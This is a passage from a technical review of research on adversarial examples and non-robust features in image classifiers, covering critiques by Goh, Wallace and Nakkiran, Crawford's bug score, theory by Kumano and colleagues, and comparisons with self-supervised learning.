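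Goh ran a similar test on CIFAR-10. He trained a robust linear classifier and used its ten outputs as features. Because these are weighted sums of pixels, he could prove that they resist L2 perturbations of up to 0.25 rather than test them with an attack. He then trained a new linear classifier on these features alone, using the 2019 datasets, and tested it on ordinary pictures. It scored 23.5% with random targets, which is well above chance, and 6.8% with fixed targets, which is below chance. The worked example shows the same pattern.

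Goh describes the 23.5% as part of a total of 88%, and the 6.8% as part of 44%. The 44% matches the CIFAR-10 result of 43.7%, but the CIFAR-10 result for random targets is 63.3%, not 88%. He probably read the wrong column, since the Restricted ImageNet result is 87.9%. Leakage looks more serious with the correct total, because Goh's features alone achieve about a quarter of the improvement over the 10% expected by chance (13.5 points out of 53.3).

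Leakage could be greater than this quarter suggests. Ten linear features are a very small sample of the robust features in a photograph, and Goh notes that features from a deep robust network might reveal more leakage. The control also suggests this. Perturbations from a robust network should mostly make slight changes to robust features, and a network trained on them with random targets scored 25.2%. However, the 63.3% network may have ignored the leaked features if it had better ones available.

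Engstrom and colleagues replied that leakage was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-target dataset. In that dataset, robust features start out strongly correlated with the wrong class, and the small change made by the perturbation cannot reverse this. They still value the random-target dataset as evidence that PGD changes features in the data and that networks can learn from labels that make no sense to people. Goh agrees that the fixed-target result is more reliable and that non-robust features plausibly account for most of its accuracy. The case for non-robust features therefore rests mainly on the fixed-target accuracy of 43.7%, not the random-target accuracy of 63.3%. The same caution applies to *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), which uses random targets.

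### Learning from wrong labels without perturbations

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the perturbations may not be needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then ran it on all 50,000 training images, kept the 18,768 it got wrong, and labelled each with the network's wrong answer. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

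In another experiment, Wallace trained a network to read MNIST digits, ran it on the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST, and saved its answers as labels, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these labelled images classified 91.0% of real MNIST digits correctly, or 94.5% after he matched the brightness and contrast of the clothing images to those of the digits.

Wallace explains the 2019 experiment as a special case of distillation. A trained network produced the wrong labels, so they contain information about that network, and a new network trained on them can partly reconstruct it. To illustrate this, he gave random labels to 32 random points in a square and trained a small network to classify all of them correctly. He then trained a second network only on adversarial examples for the first. The second network classified 23 of the original 32 points correctly, although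 the random labels had no real pattern to learn.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that distillation takes place, but argue that it transfers features. The 2019 results hold when the new network has a different architecture, so it cannot be copying weights. A half-trained network might, for example, associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse in a field "frog". A new network trained on that label learns the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first network that were unrelated to the real classes, the new network would have learned those quirks and failed on the test set.

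The 2019 result differs from the 32-point result in its test set. Wallace tested his second network on the same points that the first had memorised, so it could score well by copying the first network's boundary, even though that boundary was meaningless. Ilyas and colleagues tested on new images labelled by people, where copying a boundary helps only if it follows real differences between the classes.

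The experiments also differ in how information reaches the new network. Wallace's labels are a trained network's predictions, so they contain information themselves, and the features behind them may well be robust, like a green background. In the random-target dataset, the label is chosen at random before the network is used, so only the perturbation can carry information about it. Wallace has shown that learning from wrong labels does not by itself prove that non-robust features exist. The argument of Ilyas and colleagues also depends on the limit on the size of the perturbation and, because of leakage, on the fixed targets.

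Engstrom and colleagues add that distillation alone cannot explain which datasets work. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that match the first network's answers just as well, but a new network trained on them learns nothing. A later section describes these examples.

### Learning and transfer

The fixed-target dataset can also test the feature account of transfer. If that account is right, the better an architecture learns one network's non-robust features, the more often that network's adversarial examples should fool it.

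Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to build the fixed-target dataset, then trained five architectures on it. They also trained separate copies of each architecture on ordinary pictures and attacked these copies with adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. The better an architecture did after training on the perturbed pictures, the more often the adversarial examples fooled the copy trained on ordinary pictures. The pattern was the same when they counted an attack as successful only if the attacked network gave the intended target class. This stricter count matters because a perturbation that merely disrupted the network would produce many different wrong classes instead of consistently producing the target.

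Engstrom and colleagues later added Nakkiran's dataset to the plot, and it fell on the same line, with little learning and little transfer. But five architectures are a small sample, and they differ in many ways. An architecture that resembles the ResNet-50 may both learn more of its features and be easier to fool with its adversarial examples, without the first causing the second.

### The order in which networks learn the two kinds

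The fixed-target result was measured at the end of training. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) reports that networks trained on data in which robust and non-robust features indicate different classes learned the robust features first, then partly forgot them as they learned the non-robust ones. If the same holds for the 2019 dataset, the split of 43.7% to 16.2% depends on when training stopped, and a network stopped earlier would have followed the robust rule more often.

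Benz and his co-authors also followed training on ordinary pictures, using a measure that needs no attack:

similarity = average of cos( gradient of the loss at x, gradient of the loss at x + random noise )

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It fell steadily during standard training but stayed close to 1 during adversarial training. Benz and colleagues interpreted the fall as a shift towards non-robust features.

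The measure is indirect because it describes how close to linear the network's response is around an image, not which features produce that response. The classifier in the worked example is linear, so its similarity is exactly 1, yet an attack reduces its accuracy to 0.27%. In a deep network, similarity may fall as the use of non-robust features grows, but a fall in similarity does not establish that their use has grown.

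The same team found that batch normalisation strengthens the effect. This common technique rescales a network's internal values using their average and spread over a batch of pictures. Adding it to a ResNet-50 raised accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from 92.2% to 95.6%, but lowered accuracy under L2 attacks of size 0.25 from 29.2% to 9.2%. In their experiments, networks without batch normalisation had difficulty learning from a dataset that mainly contained non-robust features. The features a network uses therefore depend partly on its design.

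The attack measurements of Wang and Horne, described in the previous section, fit this order only loosely. If networks began with robust features and moved to non-robust ones only later, PGD attacks should have failed much more often early in training, but their success rate rose only slightly as training went on. Wang and Horne also conclude that networks use both kinds of feature from the beginning, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that heavy reliance on non-robust features starts at a certain stage. Their data fit a milder claim, that non-robust features matter from early on and somewhat more as accuracy improves. The success rate of attacks that rotate and shift the image showed no trend.

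### Why learning from perturbations works

Kumano et al. gave the first mathematical explanation of how a network can learn real classes from wrongly labelled images. They consider a network with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of two images a and b, written ⟨a, b⟩, measures how similar the images are. They assume that this sum is close to zero for any two training images, which means that the images are nearly orthogonal.

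Under these assumptions, an earlier theorem shows that after very long training the network classifies a picture z by the sign of ⟨S, z⟩, where

S = λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + … + λ_N y_N x_N

Here x₁ to x_N are the training pictures, y₁ to y_N are their labels, and the λs are positive weights. S is a template that adds up the pictures of one class and subtracts those of the other. The most effective perturbation towards a target t moves the picture along this template:

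perturbation = ε · t · S / ‖S‖

where ‖S‖ is the length of S. So a perturbation that looks like noise is really a faint blend of the whole training set.

Next, a new network trains on the perturbed pictures with the labels t. By the same theorem, it classifies z using a weighted sum of t · ⟨x + perturbation, z⟩ over the training pictures. This splits into two parts:

- The pictures contribute t · ⟨x, z⟩, which has a random sign if the targets are random.
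- The perturbations contribute t · ε · t · ⟨S, z⟩ / ‖S‖. Since t · t = 1, the target drops out and leaves ε · ⟨S, z⟩ / ‖S‖, which is the same for every training picture and has the same sign as the first network's answer.

Over many training pictures, the contributions of the pictures themselves largely cancel because their signs are random, while the contributions of the perturbations add up. For a test picture that is slightly similar to many training pictures, the average contribution of the pictures shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and that of the perturbations only in proportion to 1/√N. With enough data, the perturbations outweigh the pictures, and the new network gives the same answers as the first. The exceptions are test pictures that closely resemble a few training pictures, because the wrong labels of those few dominate the result.

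The theory also predicts an even closer match if the perturbations are added to random noise instead of photographs. Experiments only partly support this. Networks trained on perturbed noise classified 28 to 33% of MNIST digits and 26 to 30% of Fashion-MNIST pictures correctly, but did no better than chance on CIFAR-10. Kumano and his co-authors suggest that noise may be too unlike photographs for the network to learn features that work on them. Their proofs also require much smaller perturbations than people use in practice.

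A second paper by the same team, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), removes several of these restrictions. It allows any training pictures and an ordinary gradient attack of any size, but the hidden layer must be so wide that its weights barely change during training. The perturbation is again close to a weighted sum of the training pictures. The two networks agree on a test picture if two simpler functions that approximate them have the same sign and are both far enough from zero. This condition assumes part of what needs proving, since the theorem does not show how often real pictures meet it.

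The theory explains the random-target result better than the fixed-target one. With two classes and fixed targets, t is always −y, so the images' own contributions no longer cancel. They add up to a term that opposes the perturbations and, in the first paper's analysis, can grow just as fast. To explain why the perturbations might still outweigh this term, Kumano and his co-authors have to assume that standard networks concentrate on non-robust features, which is what the fixed-target experiment is meant to test. Their proofs also do not distinguish between the two kinds of feature, because the template S contains every pattern that separates the classes, including robust ones. A network that learns from S may therefore be learning partly from leakage.

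## Perturbations that fool one network and teach others nothing

Nakkiran changed the ordinary attacks used in the previous section so that they fool one network but leave similar networks unaffected. A new network trained on these images learns almost nothing about the real classes. He concluded that some adversarial examples change predictive patterns in the data, while others exploit quirks of one trained network, which he calls bugs.

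### Fooling one network and sparing the others

Nakkiran attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, called f below. He also trained ten more ResNet-18s with different seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Ordinary PGD towards a target class t lowers L(f, x, t), the loss of f on that class. Nakkiran's attack lowers

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y) over the ten other networks

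where y is the correct label. The first term pushes f towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten networks right. A pattern that predicts t in the data should push all eleven networks towards t, so the second term works against it. Changes that affect only f carry no such penalty.

He then tested the images on a new ResNet-18 that had not been used in the attack, and counted a transfer only if this network predicted the target class.

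| Limit | Attack | Fools f | Fools the new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| L2, 2.5 | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| L2, 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Extending the worked example shows how such perturbations can exist. Every input gets 400 extra coordinates that are always zero in the data. Ordinary gradient training never changes the weights on these coordinates, because a weight on a zero input has no effect on the loss, so they keep their random starting values of, say, +0.005 or −0.005. An attacker who shifts each extra coordinate by 0.3 in the most damaging direction changes the total by 400 × 0.3 × 0.005 = 0.6. The total is usually about 0.17, so the answer flips. In a second network the extra weights have different random signs, and the same shift changes its total by only about 0.03, which is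 rarely enough to flip the answer.

### What a new network learns

Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with both attacks and, as in 2019, scored the new networks against the correct labels and against labels shifted to the next class.

| Limit | Attack | Correct label | Next label |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | Nakkiran's | 2.5% | 75.9% |
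| L2, 2.5 | PGD | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned the shifted labels, much as it would have from unperturbed images. An attack can therefore fool f without giving an image features that another network can learn from. The comparison also supports the feature account of PGD. Both attacks used the same photographs, labels and limits, so PGD's extra 21 points on correct labels under the L-infinity limit must come from something that it adds and Nakkiran's attack avoids.

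The PGD rows also weaken the 2019 finding by Ilyas and colleagues of a clear preference for non-robust features, by 43.7% to 16.2%. In Nakkiran's L-infinity run with ordinary PGD, robust features led by 40.4% to 23.7%, and in his L2 run non-robust features led only narrowly. His attack took ten steps instead of 100, and his L2 limit was five times as large. The type of limit alone does not explain the reversal, since Kumano and colleagues got 51.5% on correct labels with an L-infinity limit. The preference for non-robust features evidently depends on the details of the attack and the training.

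Nakkiran also pointed out that the 2019 result provides a way to sabotage training. Class names are arbitrary, so the same perturbations should work if the images keep their correct labels. A network trained on them would learn to predict the previous class in the list, such as "bird" for a cat. Based on the 2019 figures, someone who made tiny changes to every CIFAR-10 training image could cause this error on 43.7% of ordinary test images.

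### Black and white squares

A network can be fragile even when the only predictive pattern in its training data is robust. Nakkiran showed this with images that are entirely black (−1) or white (+1), apart from random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel. The images are labelled by colour, but 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that averages the pixels can tell black from white under any L-infinity attack smaller than 0.9.

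Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its classification of almost every test image. The network had still been robust after its first pass through the data. According to Nakkiran, it first learns the simple rule and later memorises the exceptions. Its output then has to change very steeply between a black square labelled "white" and nearly identical squares labelled "black", and an attacker can exploit that steepness.

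Whether this counts as vulnerability without non-robust features depends on the definition. The trained network's output predicts the label on ordinary squares, but a tiny change can reverse it, so it is a useful non-robust feature under the 2019 definitions. Nakkiran regards this as a fault in the definitions. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile function that agrees with it on all the data, so by this standard every dataset contains non-robust features.

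In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept that bugs exist and call the squares a neat demonstration of them. Their claim requires only that some adversarial examples use non-robust features, so removing every bug would still leave networks vulnerable. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the definition. Neither side measured how often an ordinary attack exploits a bug.

### A score for each adversarial example

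Crawford and colleagues proposed such a measurement. They train four more networks in the same way as the attacked one, with different seeds, and average the four outputs. If an attack changes features that other training runs also use, this average should change between the original image and the attacked one. If the attack exploits a bug, the average should hardly move. The score is

JS(average output on original, average output on attacked image) ÷ typical JS between the two classes

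JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of class probabilities, p and q. It is usually the square root of

½ · Σ p · log(p/m) + ½ · Σ q · log(q/m)

where m is the average of p and q, and each sum runs over the classes. The distance is zero if p and q are identical. The divisor is the average distance between ordinary images of the original class and ordinary images of the attacker's class. It is needed because networks that give more confident answers have larger distances between classes.

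Suppose an attack changes a network's answer from "dog" to "frog". A score of 1 means that, according to the four other networks, the attacked image differs from the original as much as a typical frog differs from a typical dog. A score near 0 means there is almost no difference, and Crawford and colleagues call such an image an adversarial bug. They treat bugs and feature changes as the ends of a continuous scale and report how many images score below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10.

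They tested the idea in two ways, both using Nakkiran's attack to make images that barely affect the other networks. First, they re-ran the 2019 experiments. New networks reached only 11.3% accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, close to chance and far below the team's figures for ordinary PGD.

In the other check, they randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the attacked images, as they had the training images. A network trained this way should rely on features that survive such changes. At 16/255, ordinary adversarial examples still produced the target class 95.1% of the time after these changes. The images from Nakkiran's attack did so only 3.9% of the time, and the network again classified 85.7% of them correctly.

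These checks show that the two ends of the scale differ as expected. They are less informative about images in the middle or about images from an ordinary attack that happen to score below 0.10.

### How the mix changes with the size of the attack

Crawford and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 in four ways and attacked each network with 100 steps of PGD towards a chosen class, under an L-infinity limit. Each cell gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10, with that network's robust accuracy in brackets.

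| Training | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.3% (66.5%) | 39.6% (3.7%) | 14.5% (0.7%) | 0.2% (0.7%) | – | – |
| Sharpness-aware | 27.8% (79.1%) | 16.2% (7.5%) | 3.8% (0.7%) | 0.2% (0.6%) | – | – |
| Adversarial | – | – | 42.8% (78.8%) | 36.6% (61.6%) | 24.5% (14.2%) | 3.5% (1.4%) |
| Standard, on the robust dataset | – | 40.3% (42.2%) | 30.9% (9.3%) | 9.6% (2.0%) | – | – |

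For the standard network, most successful attacks look like bugs at 1/255, but almost none do at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than altering a feature, and that PGD tends to alter features instead when the limit is large enough. The pattern was similar on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, where the share of low scores fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

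Bugs still exist at 8/255, despite the 0.2% figure. Any perturbation permitted at 1/255 is also permitted at 8/255, so the images that had a bug within the smaller limit still have it. PGD rarely produces a pure bug at 8/255 because it normally keeps strengthening the target class after the network's answer has changed, and by the time it stops, it has usually altered shared features as well. Nakkiran's attack, also limited to 8/255, fooled a standard network on 98.6% of images but hardly ever fooled another one, so nearly every image has a bug within that limit.

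### Adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimisation

Adversarial training makes both types of attack harder. Crawford and colleagues measured the smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer by altering features it shares with the four other networks. To find it, they followed the gradient of those networks and checked whether the attacked network changed its answer. The average size was 0.013 for the standard network and 0.051 for the adversarially trained one, or about 3/255 and 13/255.

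They also describe adversarially trained networks as strikingly resistant to bugs. This is true for small perturbations but harder to judge for larger ones. At 5/255, low-scoring attacks fooled the adversarially trained network on roughly 4% of all test images and the standard network on about 14%. At 8/255, they fooled the adversarially trained network on about 10% and the standard network on less than 1%. The order probably reverses because PGD tends to alter shared features in the standard network when larger perturbations are allowed.

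Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, perturbs the network's weights during training instead of the images. It looks for weights w that minimise

average of max over small changes e of L(w + e, x, y)

so that the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Earlier researchers had noticed that SAM makes networks somewhat robust to small attacks, and suggested that it encourages robust features, as adversarial training does. Crawford and colleagues found otherwise. At 1/255, SAM raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%, while the share of low scores among successful attacks fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the smallest perturbation that altered shared features was still 0.013, the same as for the standard network. On SVHN the share of low scores at 3/255 dropped from 34.7% to 0.2%, again with no increase in the perturbation needed to alter features.

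The image counts behind these percentages support that conclusion. The standard network classified 94.1% of ordinary images correctly, and the attack at 1/255 lowered its accuracy by about 28 points, about 18 from low-scoring attacks and 10 from higher-scoring ones. If the SAM network was equally accurate on ordinary images, the attack lowered its accuracy by 15 points, about 4 from low-scoring attacks and 11 from the rest. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from a drop in low-scoring attacks.

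Crawford and colleagues explain the effect by the shape of the loss around each image. They plotted the loss for the target class around a low-scoring image and found that the image lay in a narrow region of low loss, so a small random change was enough to undo the attack. Images with altered features lay in wider regions of low loss, like those around ordinary photographs.

### Why the robust dataset gives so little robustness

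Crawford and colleagues also built their own version of the robust dataset. As with the original, a network trained on it was much less robust than an adversarially trained one. Against perturbations of up to 3/255, it scored 42.2%, compared with 83.2% for the adversarially trained network. At 8/255, the scores were 2.0% and 61.6%. On ordinary images, the two networks' scores differed by only about 3 points.

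One possible explanation for the gap, offered by *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), is that robust features are not enough to make a network robust. Bugs could still make the network vulnerable, since standard training on the robust dataset does not protect against them. If so, most successful attacks on the network should have low scores, but only 9.6% scored below 0.10 at 8/255. The attacks at 8/255 mostly changed features that other networks trained in the same way also used, so those features must have been fragile. Bugs matter more at 3/255, where 40.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.10.

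The team also used the network trained on the robust dataset to rebuild the images by the same procedure. If its features were robust, the new images should have resembled their targets. Instead, they looked like their starting images, as they do with a standard network. However, the team compared the images only by eye, and a network with many bugs might produce similar ones.

Crawford and colleagues conclude that non-robust features had returned, because a network can compute the same robust feature in different ways. Suppose a unit in the robust network responds to dogs' ears. Rebuilding an image to activate that unit may add both the broad outline of an ear and the fine edges along it. A new network can learn to detect ears from the fine edges alone, which an attacker can easily change. The robust dataset determines which features should predict the label, but not how a new network computes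 them.

Two earlier papers support the same conclusion. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same patterns as robust ones. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022) reports that the representations of robust networks overlap heavily with those of non-robust networks of many designs. If these claims are right, the assumption behind the 2019 procedure is false, because matching a robust network's features must also change some other features.

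### Do different training runs share their features?

The score measures changes to features only if networks trained with different seeds use the same features. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and expect it to fail for some designs and datasets, especially where performance varies a lot between training runs.

They base it partly on *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, in which Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues compared the classes that networks assigned to points on flat slices through the space of possible images. Each slice passed through three training images. Two ResNet-18s trained with different seeds agreed on 83.74% of points. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) offers more direct support, because it compares networks by how well attacks transfer between them. Across 69 designs, changing the seed or the training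 settings made less difference than changing the design.

The slices of Somepalli and colleagues run between photographs, but adversarial perturbations point in other directions. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. They built images from random noise to match one network's representation of a photograph, and showed these images to both networks. The two standard networks gave the same answer on only 52% of the images built from the first network, and on 35% of those built from the second. Two adversarially trained networks agreed on 89% and 90%.

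The two standard networks' representations of ordinary photographs had scored 0.967 out of 1 on a common measure of similarity. Networks can evidently respond alike to photographs while relying on different patterns in them, because the patterns occur together. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared networks trained to resist perturbations of various sizes. As robustness increased, the networks agreed more often about images rebuilt from one network's features but less often about ordinary images.

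The assumption therefore seems much safer for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones. A low score for a standard network may indicate either a bug or a predictive pattern that this network learned and the other four did not. If some low scores reflect such patterns, the 64.3% at 1/255 overstates the share of bugs. The low agreement that Nanda and colleagues found is ambiguous in the same way, because the procedure that matches a standard network's representation can also exploit that network's bugs.

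The score could also be wrong in the other direction. The five networks start from different seeds but learn from the same images and labels, so they might share accidents of that training set. In Nakkiran's squares, every network that reproduces the training labels must memorise the same wrong ones. An attack that exploits these memorised errors might therefore affect all five networks and look like a change of features. Shared training data cannot fully explain transfer, though, because adversarial examples also transfer between networks trained on separately collected data, as Ilyas and his co-authors noted. Training the four comparison networks on different images would help distinguish a change of features from shared accidents of the training set.

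Waseda et al. (2023), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found that an adversarial example can lead two networks to different wrong answers when they use the same non-robust features differently. Crawford and colleagues' score reflects some of these cases because it rises whenever the average output changes, regardless of which class gains, while Nakkiran's transfer figures count only predictions of the target class.

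The result for SAM is especially sensitive to the assumption. Somepalli and colleagues found that SAM raised agreement between seeds from 83.74% to 87.22%. If SAM makes networks more alike, an attack on one will affect the others more, and scores will rise even if bugs are as common as before. But greater similarity would have turned low-scoring attacks into higher-scoring ones, and by the estimate above, higher-scoring attacks became only slightly more common. It also would not explain why the attacked network itself became more robust at 1/255.

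Finally, bugs are probably not isolated blind spots. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around 100 CIFAR-10 test images for directions in which a small change alters a network's answer, each at right angles to the previous ones. They found 50 such directions around an image, and the distance to the nearest change of answer grew only slowly from one to the next. Between these directions, the distance mostly varied smoothly. They did not test whether the perturbations fool other networks. But with so many ways to fool a network, some can follow patterns shared across networks, while others depend on the accidents of one training run.

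## Non-robust features under self-supervised learning

The networks in the experiments described so far learned from labelled images, which is called supervised learning. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (NeurIPS 2023), Ang Li, Yifei Wang and two co-authors argue that testing only supervised networks is too narrow, because a pattern that helps only those networks may be a shortcut specific to their training method rather than a real feature of the image.

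They compare non-robust features to backdoors. An attacker can plant a mark in the training images of one class, and a network trained on those images will learn to classify by the mark. The mark is useful for classification but has nothing to do with the objects. They think a real feature should help a network whatever method it is trained with.

The comparison with backdoors is imperfect. A backdoor mark predicts the label only in images where someone has planted it, but the networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on perturbed images could classify unaltered test images. Non-robust features are therefore still useful by the 2019 definition, and the objection depends on a stricter one.

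### Learning without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled images by giving it a task that the images themselves can supply. Ang Li and colleagues used three such methods:

- Contrastive learning makes two randomly altered versions of each image, for instance by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the network to represent them similarly to each other and differently from other images.
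- Masked image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in.
- Diffusion models learn to remove random noise from images.

Each method trains an encoder without labels. The encoder is the part of the network that turns an image into a representation. Researchers usually evaluate it by linear probing. They freeze its weights, train a linear classifier on its representations of labelled images, and measure the classifier's accuracy on test images.

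### Usefulness across learning methods

The new definitions treat a feature as a filter g, which turns an image x into an image g(x) that contains only that feature. A learning method T trains an encoder f on the filtered images. The feature's usefulness under T is the accuracy of the best linear classifier p on top of that encoder:

U(g, T) = max over p of the share of images x for which p(f(x)) = y

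Some methods do better than others even on unfiltered images, so Ang Li and colleagues divide by the accuracy that the same method reaches with all features available:

relative usefulness = U(g, T) ÷ U(all features, T)

If a method scores 80% after training on ordinary images and 60% after training on filtered ones, the feature's relative usefulness is 0.75. The worst-case relative usefulness is the lowest value across all the methods, and a feature counts as truly useful only if this value is high.

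Taking the lowest value makes the standard very strict, because a feature fails if even one method discards it. For example, contrastive learning with random recolouring trains a network to ignore colour, so colour would score poorly even on a dataset where it predicts the label well.

### The experiment

The team built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They used the 2019 procedure of matching the representation of a robust or a standard network, both trained with labels. They then trained encoders on each version by supervised learning and by the three self-supervised methods. They trained each linear classifier on the same version as its encoder and tested it on ordinary images. The table gives the relative usefulness.

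| Dataset | Features | Masked modelling | Contrastive | Diffusion | Supervised | Stated worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Robust | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 | 0.672 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Non-robust | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 | 0.134 |

The stated worst cases for Tiny-ImageNet do not match the other columns, whose lowest values are 0.691 and 0.074. Either way, robust features work well under every method, while non-robust features work well only under supervised learning. Ang Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one learning method.

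Despite their low scores, the self-supervised encoders did learn something from the non-robust dataset. Guessing gets 10% on CIFAR-10, so a worthless feature would have a relative usefulness of 0.10 to 0.15 under a method that scores between 67% and 100% on ordinary images. The encoders got 0.31 to 0.51.

The methods also used different architectures. Masked modelling used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and diffusion used a U-Net, which outputs images. Only the contrastive encoder had the same ResNet design as the supervised network. Ilyas and colleagues had found that some architectures learn a given network's non-robust features much better than others, so part of the fall under masked modelling and diffusion may come from the change in architecture. The team also used default training settings for every method, without tuning them to the new datasets.

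### Faint features and prominent ones

The two datasets differ in more than the robustness of their features. Ang Li and colleagues let each non-robust image differ from its starting image by at most 0.5 in L2 distance, but set no limit for the robust images. A non-robust image labelled "dog" can therefore still show a truck with a faint dog pattern on top, while its robust counterpart can have a dog's visible shapes.

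A supervised network can find the faint pattern because it is the only thing that the images labelled "dog" have in common. A self-supervised network trains without those labels. The visible truck is far more useful than the pattern for telling images apart or filling in missing patches, so the encoder may represent the truck and drop the pattern, leaving the linear classifier without the feature it needs to predict "dog".

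Changing the worked example from the first section shows how large this effect can be. The strong coordinate is now +10 or −10 instead of +1 or −1, because a visible object changes many pixels by a lot. Suppose a self-supervised method must compress each input to one number with a linear formula, then reconstruct the input from that number as closely as possible. The best choice is the direction in which the inputs vary most. The strong coordinate has a variance of 100, while the best combination of the 400 weak coordinates, their sum divided by 20, has a variance of only 10. The method therefore keeps the strong coordinate and discards the weak ones.

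In a non-robust dataset, the strong coordinate comes from a random example and the weak ones match the label. A linear classifier on top of the compressed number would score 50%, which is chance. A supervised classifier trained on the same inputs would learn to use the weak coordinates and score 99.87% on ordinary inputs. The weak coordinates predict the label equally well in both cases. They fail under the self-supervised method because they are faint, not because they are an artefact of training on labels.

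### Features taken from self-supervised networks

A poor score under another training method may also mean that the method relies on different non-robust features, since those in the main experiment came from a supervised network. In an appendix, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* tests the reverse case, with non-robust features that come from self-supervised methods. It computes small perturbations that serve each self-supervised method's own objective. For contrastive learning, the perturbed image's representation had to be close to that of a chosen clean image. For the other two methods, the network had to be able to recover the clean image from the perturbed one. Encoders were then trained on the perturbed images with each of the four methods. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the procedure started from other images.

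| Source of the non-robust features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked modelling | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 22.2% | 41.8% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Masked modelling | 14.1% | 9.3% | 32.8% | 21.8% |
| Diffusion | 12.5% | 9.9% | 18.3% | 39.4% |

Each method learned best from its own features and did little better than chance with most of the others. Ang Li and colleagues count this as further evidence for method-specific shortcuts. The results also show that each method, supervised or not, finds its own non-robust features, which other methods have trouble learning. A contrastive encoder, for example, got 41.8% from non-robust features produced without labels. This contradicts *Natural Jammers*, an October 2026 study, which cites the 2023 paper as showing that non-robust features are "useful only under supervised objectives".

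Starting from random noise instead of other images partly tests the idea that visible objects drown out faint patterns, because noise contains no objects. The contrastive encoder's score on its own features rose from 41.8% to 60.0%, as that idea predicts. But the scores of masked modelling and diffusion on their own features fell to 22.2% and 31.1%, so competition from visible objects can't be the whole explanation.

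Later work has used much stronger self-supervised networks to create training images. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) optimises a single synthetic image per class using the features of DINO-v2, a large network of this kind. A linear classifier trained only on these images reached 75% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83% for one trained on all 1.3 million real images. The classifier worked on top of the same DINO-v2 network used to create the images, so this result does not show that a different network could learn the features. The method also does not separate robust features from non-robust ones.

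### Self-supervised networks under attack

If vulnerability came mainly from shortcuts that labels encourage, an encoder trained without labels should be much harder to attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) examined the 2023 claim by comparing seven self-supervised ResNet-50s with a supervised one. On ImageNet, the supervised network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to an average of 34.5% across several attacks, a relative loss of 55%. Of the self-supervised networks, five lost between 46% and 53%, one lost 55%, and one lost 57%.

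The training recipe mattered more than the absence of labels. Three successive versions of MoCo, a contrastive method, lost 71%, 52% and 46% of their accuracy. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of the first improvement to layers that the second version adds on top of the encoder during training. When they reused the encoders to outline or locate objects, the supervised and self-supervised networks were about equally vulnerable.

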